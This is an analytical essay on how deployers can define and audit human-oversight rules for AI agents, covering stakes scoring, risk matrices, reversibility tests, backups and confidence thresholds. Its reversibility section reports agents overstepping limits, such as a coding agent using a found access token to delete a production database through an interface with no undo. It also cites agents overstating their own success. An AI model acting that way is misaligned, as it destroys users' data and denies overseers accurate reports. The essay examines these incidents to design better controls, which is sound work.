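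Local Law 144 requires an auditor independent of the employer to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer must publish the 0.7 but doesn't have to act on it under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

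Employers can also strongly influence whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. For example, an employer is covered if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and work experience 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally and never uses the score to overrule the others. The software is the same in both cases, and an outsider cannot see the weights.

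*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

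The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have emailed their notices to applicants, and others may have decided that their tool was not covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

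The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. The tools may have been fair, and the study cannot prove that employers hid bad results. But employers had good reason to hide them, because publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue them, while the city's fine was at most 1,500 dollars per violation per day.

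The law also leaves auditors considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that its rules do not settle how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that the city's guidance does not distinguish ratios for each position from a ratio for all positions together. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. Each job has a ratio of 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1, which indicates equal selection rates. Conformity figures for agents can mislead in the same way. If a firm obtained approval for all 990 refunds that needed it but for none of the ten deletions that did, it could report 99% conformity.

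In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with bias audits, reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

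Two public bodies checked the same companies against the same law and reached very different results. This is some evidence that the law's requirements are hard to audit consistently, but carelessness explains part of the gap. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 problems were also only potential violations, so a fuller investigation might have ruled some of them out.

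DCWP said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

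Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots before the department contacts them.

Some of this experience carries over to AI agents. Like an employer judging how heavily it relies on a score, a deployer judging which of its agent's actions are high-stakes has an incentive to give the answer that creates less work. Complaints are also likely to be a poor guide to agents' errors, since a customer who is refused a refund may not know that an agent made the decision.

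The comparison has limits. About four months after enforcement began, the students could see only what employers had put online, while a regulator with legal powers could ask a deployer for its agent's logs. Bias auditors also had a common measure, the impact ratio, but human oversight of agents has no equivalent yet. The New York evidence mainly concerns whether employers disclosed audits, so it cannot show whether publishing an oversight rule would lead a deployer to make it stricter.

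Wright and colleagues recommend defining a covered tool by what it produces, such as a score or ranking of applicants, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. An oversight rule for agents could likewise apply to "every refund the agent pays", which an auditor can find by filtering the payment log. If the rule instead applied to "every refund in which the agent plays a substantial part", the auditor would have to ask the firm which refunds qualify.

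## Stakes: how much harm, and to whom

A deployer can state exactly which actions its rule covers without explaining to an auditor why some need approval and others don't. The usual reason is stakes, meaning how much harm an action could do if it is wrong, and to whom. Suppose Firm A's agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund of 4,000 euros. The customer loses eight times the largest refund the agent can pay without approval, but the refusal has no stakes if Firm A counts only its own money.

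### Which harms, whose harms, how bad a case

Harm can be lost money, an injury, a leaked address or a job applicant's lost chance. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, rates several kinds of harm separately and uses the highest as the overall rating. A minor injury on a wet kitchen floor gets the lowest rating for injury but a slightly higher one for reputation, because an internal committee would look into it, so the reputation rating counts. This method avoids adding injuries to euros, but an error that does serious harm in three ways scores no higher than one that does equally serious harm in one way. Somebody also still has to decide which leaks are as bad as which financial losses.

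The FSB's June draft separates the materiality of an AI use (its importance to the firm) from its risk (the harm it could do to the firm or its customers). An agent with a minor task can therefore be high-risk if it has access to sensitive data. This definition of risk leaves out people outside the firm who are not its customers. For example, if a fraudster orders goods in a stranger's name and the firm's agent changes the delivery address, the stranger may receive the demand for payment.

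The score also depends on how bad an outcome the firm imagines. Suppose one in 100 of the agent's emails contains a slip that costs 5 euros to correct, and one in 10,000 sends a customer's file to the wrong person, which costs 20,000 euros. The expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is about 2 euros per email. This figure measures risk rather than stakes, because it includes how likely each error is. An email could also do more than 20,000 euros of damage, so a firm that scores the worst case it can imagine will treat nearly every action as grave.

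Talbot recommends rating the "worst credible" case. A slip in the kitchen could kill someone, but he wouldn't normally rate it as fatal. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the UK's National Risk Register as using reasonable worst cases. Auditors need numerical cutoffs to apply "credible" and "reasonable" consistently. In the email example, about one error in 101 is a leak. A firm would score the email at 5 euros if it disregarded the worst 1% of errors, but at 20,000 euros if it disregarded only the worst 0.1%.

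### Legal lists and factor scores

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses instead of using scores. Two auditors will usually agree on whether an agent screens job applicants, but the list doesn't account for what the agent can do.

IMDA instead lists five factors that affect how severe an error would be. It gives no scores, so the scores below, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), are invented. The first agent is Firm A's customer-service agent, and the second reads job applications and drafts a ranking for a recruiter.

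| IMDA's impact factor | What raises the impact | Customer-service agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Little tolerance for error; critical processes depend on the agent | 1 | 3 |
| Access to sensitive data | Personal or confidential data, especially if the agent can store it between sessions | 3 | 3 |
| Access to external systems | The agent can leak data to outsiders or disrupt their systems | 2 | 1 |
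| Scope of actions | The agent can change data as well as read it, or has many tools | 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Changes are hard to undo, for example because they create a contract | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | 9 |

The Act's list would include only the recruitment agent, yet the customer-service agent has the higher total. If the firm decides that the domain matters most and triples its weight, the recruitment agent leads 15 to 14. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) argues more generally that such scores and weights can be highly subjective. An auditor who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the firm chose its weights before or after it saw the result.

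IMDA calls its factors non-exhaustive, and none of them directly covers how many people an error would affect or how badly. A firm has to consider this under "domain and use case" or add its own factor. A deployer can also combine the two approaches by treating every use on the legal list as high-stakes and scoring the rest. This at least stops the deployer from choosing convenient weights that put recruitment in the lowest tier.

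### Harms that a score for each action misses

Firms also have to choose what to score. The FSB's draft assesses a whole use of AI, IMDA applies its factors to a use case but its approval checkpoints to actions, and Dayos scored types of help-desk ticket. Suppose Firm A's agent misreads a new returns policy and wrongly pays 1,000 customers 40 euros each. Every payment is far below the 500-euro limit, and a running total for each customer wouldn't help, because each receives only one payment. The firm loses 40,000 euros, but it would see that amount as the stakes only if it scored the whole deployment, since scoring each action would put them at 40 euros.

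Adding up small harms requires numbers, such as a thousand losses of 40 euros, which total 40,000 euros. Ratings such as "low" and "medium" can't be added this way. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard's warning that users of such ratings cannot say how many low risks equal a medium one.

Even in a high-stakes deployment, a person can check a sample of refunds instead of approving each one. These 1,000 errors have one cause, so a reviewer who finds one can stop the rest. If the reviewer checks a random one in 20 refunds as the agent pays them, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the first 60 bad refunds. The firm will have lost 2,400 euros on those 60. If the errors were unrelated, finding one would do little to prevent the others.

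The same misreading could instead lead the agent to underpay 1,000 customers by 40 euros each. The firm would gain 40,000 euros, and few customers would complain about such a small amount. A firm that scores only its own losses would have no reason to look for this error.

Actions can also be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose an agent opens a customer's file to check an order, and three steps later pastes the file's contents into an email to a courier. Reading a file changes nothing, and emailing a courier is routine, but together they result in a data breach. For this reason, *Ramasamy S independent response*, submitted to the FSB, objects to assessing components one by one and proposes assessing what a system has authority to do from end to end. IMDA likewise warns that a made-up inventory figure early in a process can lead an agent to order far too much or too little later.

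One solution is to score a read by the worst thing the agent could do with the data using its other tools. Reading the file is then high-stakes only if the agent can send data outside the firm, and low-stakes otherwise. This may exaggerate the risk, since most reads never lead to an email. A more precise method is to track the data and raise the email's score only if the agent opened a confidential file earlier in the task. IMDA suggests a similar technique, taint tracing, for following *untrusted* data through a system.

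A small financial loss can seriously harm the person who bears it. A wrongly refused refund of 60 euros is trivial to a retailer with sales of 20 million euros, but may decide whether a customer can buy food that week. Deployers rarely know a customer's income, and collecting it to measure harm would create another store of sensitive data, so it would be easier to ask customers how much a decision matters to them. IMDA suggests letting users set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. A retailer could similarly let customers mark a request as urgent and score a refusal one band higher if they do. Some customers would exaggerate, but each false claim would add only a few minutes of review.

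### The risk matrix and its faults

Organisations often combine stakes with likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side, bands of impact on the other, and a rating in each cell. In this example, the impact scale ends at 100,000 euros.

| Likelihood of error | Impact below 1,000 euros | 1,000 to 10,000 euros | 10,000 to 100,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Low | Medium | High |
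| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium (action Y) | Medium |
| Below 1% | Low | Low (action X) | Low |

Action X goes wrong 0.9% of the time and then costs 9,900 euros, so its expected loss is 0.009 × 9,900 = 89.10 euros. Action Y goes wrong 1.1% of the time and then costs 1,100 euros, so its expected loss is 12.10 euros. X's expected loss is more than seven times Y's, but the matrix rates Y higher because only Y's likelihood is above the 1% line, and the two impacts fall in the same band despite a ninefold difference.

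A 5% chance of losing 2,000 euros and a 0.5% chance of losing 20,000 euros both have an expected loss of 100 euros, but the matrix rates the first medium and the second low. Moving the lines between cells would correct this pair but misrank others. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal expected loss form a curve that slopes down across the grid, whereas the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. The curve therefore has to cut through cells.

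Changing the ratings doesn't solve the problem either. The risk analyst Tony Cox proved that only one arrangement of three ratings on a three-by-three grid meets three modest conditions. First, every risk rated high must exceed every risk rated low. Second, a risk that grows steadily must pass through medium on its way from low to high. Third, equal risks must get equal ratings, but only at the extremes. The grid above uses that arrangement and still misranks X and Y.

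Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour and colleagues explain this with a four-cell grid that rates a hazard low if both its frequency and its severity are low, and medium if only one is. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 has a risk of 0.035 and is rated medium. One with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low. Every medium hazard in this example carries less risk than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than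 using the matrix.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest to make their worst hazards rare. They tested the problem on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, where frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix ranked the real infections correctly, though its low band covered a thousandfold range of risk. Wrong rankings appeared only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections to fill a gap in the data. A matrix can therefore misrank hazards, but how often this matters depends on which hazards a firm has.

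People also disagree about which cell of a risk matrix a hazard belongs in. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of public leisure activities and found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection.

### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot, who helped build a risk-assessment platform that includes matrices, replies that no method ranks every pair of risks correctly. A matrix is meant to sort a long list of risks into rough priorities and start discussion, and he says most of its faults arise only when people use it on its own. He also argues that separate teams will reach similar ratings if they define each risk and each band precisely. Ball and Watt trace the disagreement in ratings to people's beliefs and worldviews, which better definitions may not change, so their results give some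 reason to doubt this claim.

Talbot also values matrices as a quick way to present risks. Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, and found that matrices did not always work better than a paragraph of text. When each band is five times the previous one, numbering the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped readers more than numbering them 1 to 5. A manager who sees "level 4" and "level 2" may assume the first is twice as large as the second, when it is 25 times as large.

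*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions. Such an assessment is hard for a deployer whose agent is new and has no error record. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices for discussion, as long as the rating alone doesn't determine the decision.

A graded oversight rule can easily break that condition. If software looks up an action's cell and sends only "medium" actions to a reviewer, the rating alone decides, and Y gets a reviewer while X does not. The defence works for a workshop in which managers decide which risks to examine first, but it is much weaker for a rule that runs thousands of times a day. A deployer that knows X's likelihood and cost well enough to place it in a cell can also multiply them instead.

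### What a deployer has to state

Others can reproduce a deployer's scores only if it writes down its choices, whether it scores harm with a matrix or in euros. Firm A might record its choices as follows.

| What to state | Firm A's answer |
|---|---|
| Harms counted | Money, including refunds wrongly refused; personal data disclosed |
| People counted | The firm, its customers and anyone else whose data the agent can reach |
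| Case scored | The harm that no more than one error in 1,000 exceeds |
| Unit | Each action, and each day's total for each type of action |
| Bands | Limits in euros, with an equivalent for data, such as one leaked address = 200 euros |
| Combining harms | Add them up in euros |
| Source of error rates | A random sample of 500 logged actions of each type every month |

An auditor might well dispute the 200 euros for a leaked address, but can at least see it and recalculate the scores with 2,000.

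The error rates also need a margin of uncertainty. If five refunds in a sample of 500 are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That range crosses the matrix's 1% line, so the sample cannot show which row refunds belong in. If each error costs 9,900 euros, the expected loss is between about 32 and 230 euros per action. Firm A should publish the range with the score and narrow it as the log grows. The FSB's draft also describes firms repeating their assessments periodically and after incidents, which matters here because an update to the agent can make last month's sample obsolete.

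## Reversibility: what can be undone, by when and by whom

Losing a record costs Firm A about 40 euros if it can restore a backup, and perhaps 10,000 euros if it can't. A deployer cannot score the stakes of a deletion without knowing whether it can restore the data. IMDA lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions, and rescheduling a meeting as an easy correction. These examples are a reasonable starting point, but they don't define "reversible", and firms can use the word in at least four senses.

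### Four senses of "reversible"

Suppose an insurer's AI agent cancels the wrong customer's car insurance and emails her to say so. She stops driving, misses a week of work and loses 600 euros in wages before anyone spots the mistake.

| Sense | Question | The cancelled policy |
|---|---|---|
| System state | Can someone put the data back as it was? | Yes: a clerk can reactivate the policy in a minute |
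| Effects in the world | Can someone undo what happened because of the action? | No: the customer has already missed a week of work |
| Legal position | Can the parties return to the rights and duties they had? | Yes: the insurer can reinstate cover from the date of the cancellation |
| Injured party | Can the firm leave that person no worse off? | Probably: it can pay her 600 euros and something for her trouble |

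An engineer who calls the cancellation reversible is probably thinking of the policy record, while the customer is thinking of her week off work.

Researchers also differ on which actions count as reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much, but this definition doesn't specify how much is too much. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three stricter conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The cancelled policy fails the last condition because the customer read the email.

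### A working test

None of these definitions asks how long a firm takes to discover its mistakes. In practice, an action is reversible only if

*time to notice + time to repair < time until the harm becomes permanent*

and someone has the authority and the means to make the repair. The time to notice should be the longest that the firm's checks normally allow. If staff review the log every 14 days, an error made just after one review waits almost 14 days for the next. If they read only a sample, they may never notice it.

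Suppose Firm A's staff review the whole log every 14 days and Firm B's staff review it every day. Both firms store their records with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. According to Railway's *Backups*, it keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If both firms take only daily backups, the newest copy of a record may already be a day old when an agent deletes the original, so the copy could expire five days later. Firm B will notice the deletion while the copy still exists, but the copy may expire before Firm A's next review.

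The table applies the test to six mistakes. Apart from the backup period, the times are invented.

| Mistake | Repair | When the harm becomes permanent | Firm A (up to 14 days to notice) | Firm B (up to 1 day to notice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a customer's file to a stranger | Recall the email: 5 minutes | The stranger opens it: 30 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| The agent pays a regular supplier twice | Deduct the money from the next invoice: 30 days | The supply contract ends: 180 days | In time | In time |
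| The agent deletes a record | Restore a daily backup: 1 hour | The last copy expires: 5 days | Too late | In time |
| The agent signs a contract for unwanted stock | Cancel under the contract's terms: 1 day | The cancellation period ends: 7 days | Too late | In time |
| The agent publishes a file of customers' addresses | Take the file down: 10 minutes | An outsider downloads it: 1 hour | Too late | Too late |
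| The agent resets a password for an intruder | Lock the account: 5 minutes | The intruder reads a confidential message: 10 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The deletion and the contract are reversible at Firm B but not at Firm A, although the agent and its actions are the same. Firm A could make the deletion reversible by adding weekly backups. The newest weekly copy is at most seven days old at the time of the deletion, so it lasts at least another 20 days. However, there may be no weekly copy of a record that a customer created on Tuesday and the agent deleted on Thursday.

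Whether a mistake can be undone depends as much on its details as on the type of action. If the email had only given a customer the wrong delivery date, a correction the next day would probably have been enough. If the agent had paid a fraudster instead of a regular supplier, the money might have been gone within an hour. Firm B would also have had no authority to withdraw it from the recipient's account, so it would have needed help from the recipient or a bank. Similarly, once the cancellation period ends, Firm A needs the seller's agreement or a court to cancel the contract.

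Whether removing the published file fully undid its publication may depend on the web server's records. If they show that nobody downloaded the file before staff removed it, the repair was complete. A firm without those records has to assume that someone downloaded it.

A firm can also give itself more time to undo an action by delaying the action's effects. If Firm B holds every email with an attachment for an hour while software checks it for customer data, staff can cancel a bad email before anyone receives it.

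### What happened after real deletions

In April 2026, an AI coding agent made by Cursor deleted the main database of PocketOS, which works mainly with car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), a blog post from Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the command directly to Railway's programming interface. That route deleted data immediately with no way to undo it, whereas Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion. A rule at PocketOS that classed database deletion as reversible because employees could undo it in the dashboard would have been wrong for the agent.

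Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports, but it later restored the data. Only Railway could make this repair, and PocketOS could not know at first whether it was possible. Railway has since announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. The delay would be long enough for Firm B, which checks daily, but not for Firm A.

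Other deletions ended differently. William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber pages and it deleted a year of his lecture notes, which he recovered through the file-storage service Dropbox (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that deleted a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish competition show. A policy document would have listed the show's backup system, but that system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed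 "the human factor" rather than AI.

### Dayos's three tiers

The automation company Dayos relies heavily on reversibility in its graded rule for IT tickets. It puts each type of ticket into one of three tiers based on scores for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. According to IMDA, replacing the company's old ticketing system with its agent took 45 days and saves 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees.

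| Tier | Share of tickets | Dayos's rating | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and carry it out without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Check logs, find the probable cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
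| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of new software to live systems, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

For each Tier 1 action, the agent records a confidence score and its reasons for classifying the ticket that way. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records every two weeks. IMDA explains that because every Tier 1 action is reversible, "errors can be corrected without any lasting damage." Dayos will reconsider keeping the agent out of Tier 3 as safeguards improve.

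Dayos did well to score the tickets before the agent went live and to give each tier a definite oversight mode. But the case for leaving engineers out of Tier 1 depends entirely on full reversibility, and password resets are not fully reversible. This objection comes from applying the working test to Dayos's table. IMDA does not raise it and reports no such incident at Dayos.

Suppose an intruder poses as an employee who has forgotten her password. The agent proposes a reset and asks the user to confirm it. This offers no protection because the user is the intruder, who confirms the reset, logs in and reads the employee's email. The employee may notice the next morning when her password fails. If she is on holiday, the error could go unnoticed for up to two weeks, until the audit. Even then, if the cross-section covers one ticket in ten, the reviewer has a 90% chance of missing it.

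Once somebody notices, an engineer can lock the account in five minutes and restore the system state, but the intruder will still know what was in the emails. In the EU, the firm would normally still have to report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it. Money may compensate a customer for a stolen card number, but hardly for a leaked medical history. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to credentials as "hard to recover" and suggest asking a person every time for actions in that class.

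A different error in the same type of ticket is fully reversible. If the agent resets the wrong employee's password and nobody else receives the new one, that employee loses ten minutes. Dayos's label fits this error but not the intruder's reset, so a deployer should assess reversibility for each serious way an action can go wrong, rather than once for each type of ticket.

Dayos might still be right to automate password resets. IMDA does not describe how the agent checks identity, but if the agent sends new passwords only to an employee's registered phone, few intruders will succeed. An immediate alert to that phone would also cut the time to notice a wrongful reset from days to minutes. A good identity check makes it unlikely that an intruder will get a password, but it does not make the mistake reversible. An auditor would test the check by trying to fool the agent, because reviewing old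 tickets cannot test it.

### Rollback software for agents

Software can make more actions reversible, but few researchers have worked on this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

The simplest way to undo an agent's mistake is to restore a saved copy of its files and running programs. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's working context, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. But restoring a local copy doesn't undo changes to outside services. If an agent updates a customer database and writes a report on the changes, restoring its local files removes the report but leaves the database changed.

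*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with compensating actions, which are operations that offset earlier ones. Before the agent changes a database, the software saves the old values of the affected rows, then records which rows changed. To roll back, it applies the stored reversals, latest first, and then restores the local files. It rejects any request that it cannot make reversible in this way. In tests on system and database administration tasks, the software added 1% to 3% to the time taken. However, the prototype handles only database operations, and it guarantees reversal only if nobody else is changing the same data.

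In a business, other people are usually working on the same files and data as the agent, so undoing its changes can erase theirs. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work in every trial. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In another test, removing a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the original would have passed. These were small tests on artificial files, but a firm that restores Monday's backup on Friday risks losing four days of orders in the same way.

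Rollback can also cause new errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compensation can fail, and that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat actions that outsiders have already seen. For example, if an agent pays an invoice and is then restored to a copy saved before the payment, it could pay the invoice again unless a separate record shows that it was paid.

Another approach is to check reversibility before the agent acts. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person rate how well each tool's effects can be reversed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their software then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

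*score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)*

If two steps score 0.95 and 0.9 and a third scores 0 because it would have to undo an effect outside the system, the total is 0. The software blocks anything below 0.8. An average would have been about 0.62, which wouldn't show that one effect is permanent.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agents' average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but one fell by 0.24 on retail tasks, from 0.46 to 0.21. Useful work often involves irreversible actions, so blocking them all can stop an agent from doing its job. The task score doesn't directly measure how much harm the software prevented. The reversibility score also leaves out how long a firm takes to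 notice an error, so Firms A and B would get the same score for the same deletion.

People can also disagree about these ratings. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original class, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. He mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so this is weak evidence of how much independent auditors would agree. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change and who could repair it. A deployer could write those assumptions down.

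### What an auditor can ask for

For every action that a deployer calls reversible, an auditor can ask in which sense it is reversible, how long the deployer has to repair it, and who can make the repair outside working hours. If that person works for a supplier, the deployer should have a contract that commits the supplier to a deadline. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups even if a customer has not set up its own, but PocketOS's experience suggests that customers should not count on them without a written promise.

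The auditor can also check settings. Undo periods vary between products. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder, while Railway's undo period is 48 hours. Roboflow's users can also empty the trash immediately, so the 30-day period offers little protection if the agent has permission to do that. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a storage volume also deletes all its backups.

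The best evidence is a timed restore drill, in which someone deletes dummy records and measures how long the firm takes to notice and restore them. The drill should use the agent's own permissions and tools, since PocketOS's agent bypassed the route that had an undo button. Someone should also change neighbouring records after the deletion, to see whether restoring the deleted ones erases those changes.

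The drill should be unannounced. If an auditor warns Firm A and then deletes 20 records, staff can restore all of them from the daily backups within an hour. If the auditor instead spreads the deletions evenly over the 14 days between reviews, without warning, staff will discover all of them at the next review but recover only about eight, because the backups will have expired for any record deleted more than five or six days earlier.

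A restore process that fails 14% of the time would still succeed in all 20 attempts in about one drill in 20, so even a perfect result is limited evidence of reliability. The auditor should therefore also ask for the results of earlier drills, including the slowest restoration and any that failed, and repeat the drill when the firm changes its hosting company or backup settings.

A firm can't rehearse recovering money from a stranger or withdrawing an email that the recipient has already read. An auditor can instead ask how much of the money from the firm's last 50 mistaken payments came back and how many days that took. The auditor can also ask what share of recalled emails had already been opened.

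## Thresholds: when a person must approve

A firm that can't have a person approve every action needs a threshold, the point on some scale at which approval becomes required. Firm A requires approval for refunds above 500 euros and Firm B for refunds above 5,000 euros. Neither firm has yet explained why it chose that amount.

### Kinds of threshold

The simplest thresholds are an amount of money or a type of action. IMDA also suggests asking for a person's approval when the agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and letting users set their own limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds actions in which the agent has little confidence.

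| Threshold | Example | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A refund above 500 euros | The payment log, and rules for vouchers, currencies and split payments |
| Action type | Deleting a record | A list that assigns every tool call to one type, and a log of the calls |
| Confidence | A score below 90% from the agent | The score, logged before anyone knew the outcome, and the outcome |
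| Unusual behaviour | A route twice as long as the median | The median on that day and the data behind it |
| User's limit | A purchase above 200 euros | The limit in force at that moment, and who set it |

Action types depend on how software sorts commands. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a developer can permanently allow a command that downloads documentation. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, the software can require approval again. An auditor who checked only the start of each command would classify both commands as the same type.

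Thresholds for unusual behaviour can drift when they are based on the agent's own behaviour. For example, a firm might require approval for any route at least twice as long as the median. If the median is 12 kilometres, a 24-kilometre route needs approval. But if the agent gradually picks longer routes until the median reaches 18, the threshold rises to 36, and a 35-kilometre route goes through without approval. The firm can prevent this by using the median from before it introduced the agent.

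### Why confidence scores need calibration

A rule that requires a person's approval when an agent's confidence is below 90% works as intended only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that actions scored at 90% are correct about 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. An auditor groups actions by score, finds the gap between the score and the share of correct actions in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

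Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds. It gives 800 of them a score of 95%, and 640 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 200 a score of 70%, and 130 of those (65%) are correct. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points. The 90% rule lets 160 wrong refunds through, but the firm would have expected 40 based on the scores.

Agents can greatly overestimate how often they succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Google's Gemini predicted that it had succeeded in 77% of tasks when it had succeeded in 22%. The error also depends on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident. A threshold that works while an agent looks up orders in the firm's database may therefore fail once the agent starts searching the web.

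*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that uncalibrated scores can still put actions in a useful order, for three ways of asking agents for their confidence. A firm could therefore send the lowest-scoring 5% of refunds to a reviewer without knowing what any score means as a probability. Even perfectly calibrated scores can't help a firm choose which actions to review if they are all the same, as when an agent is right 99% of the time and gives every action a score of 99%.

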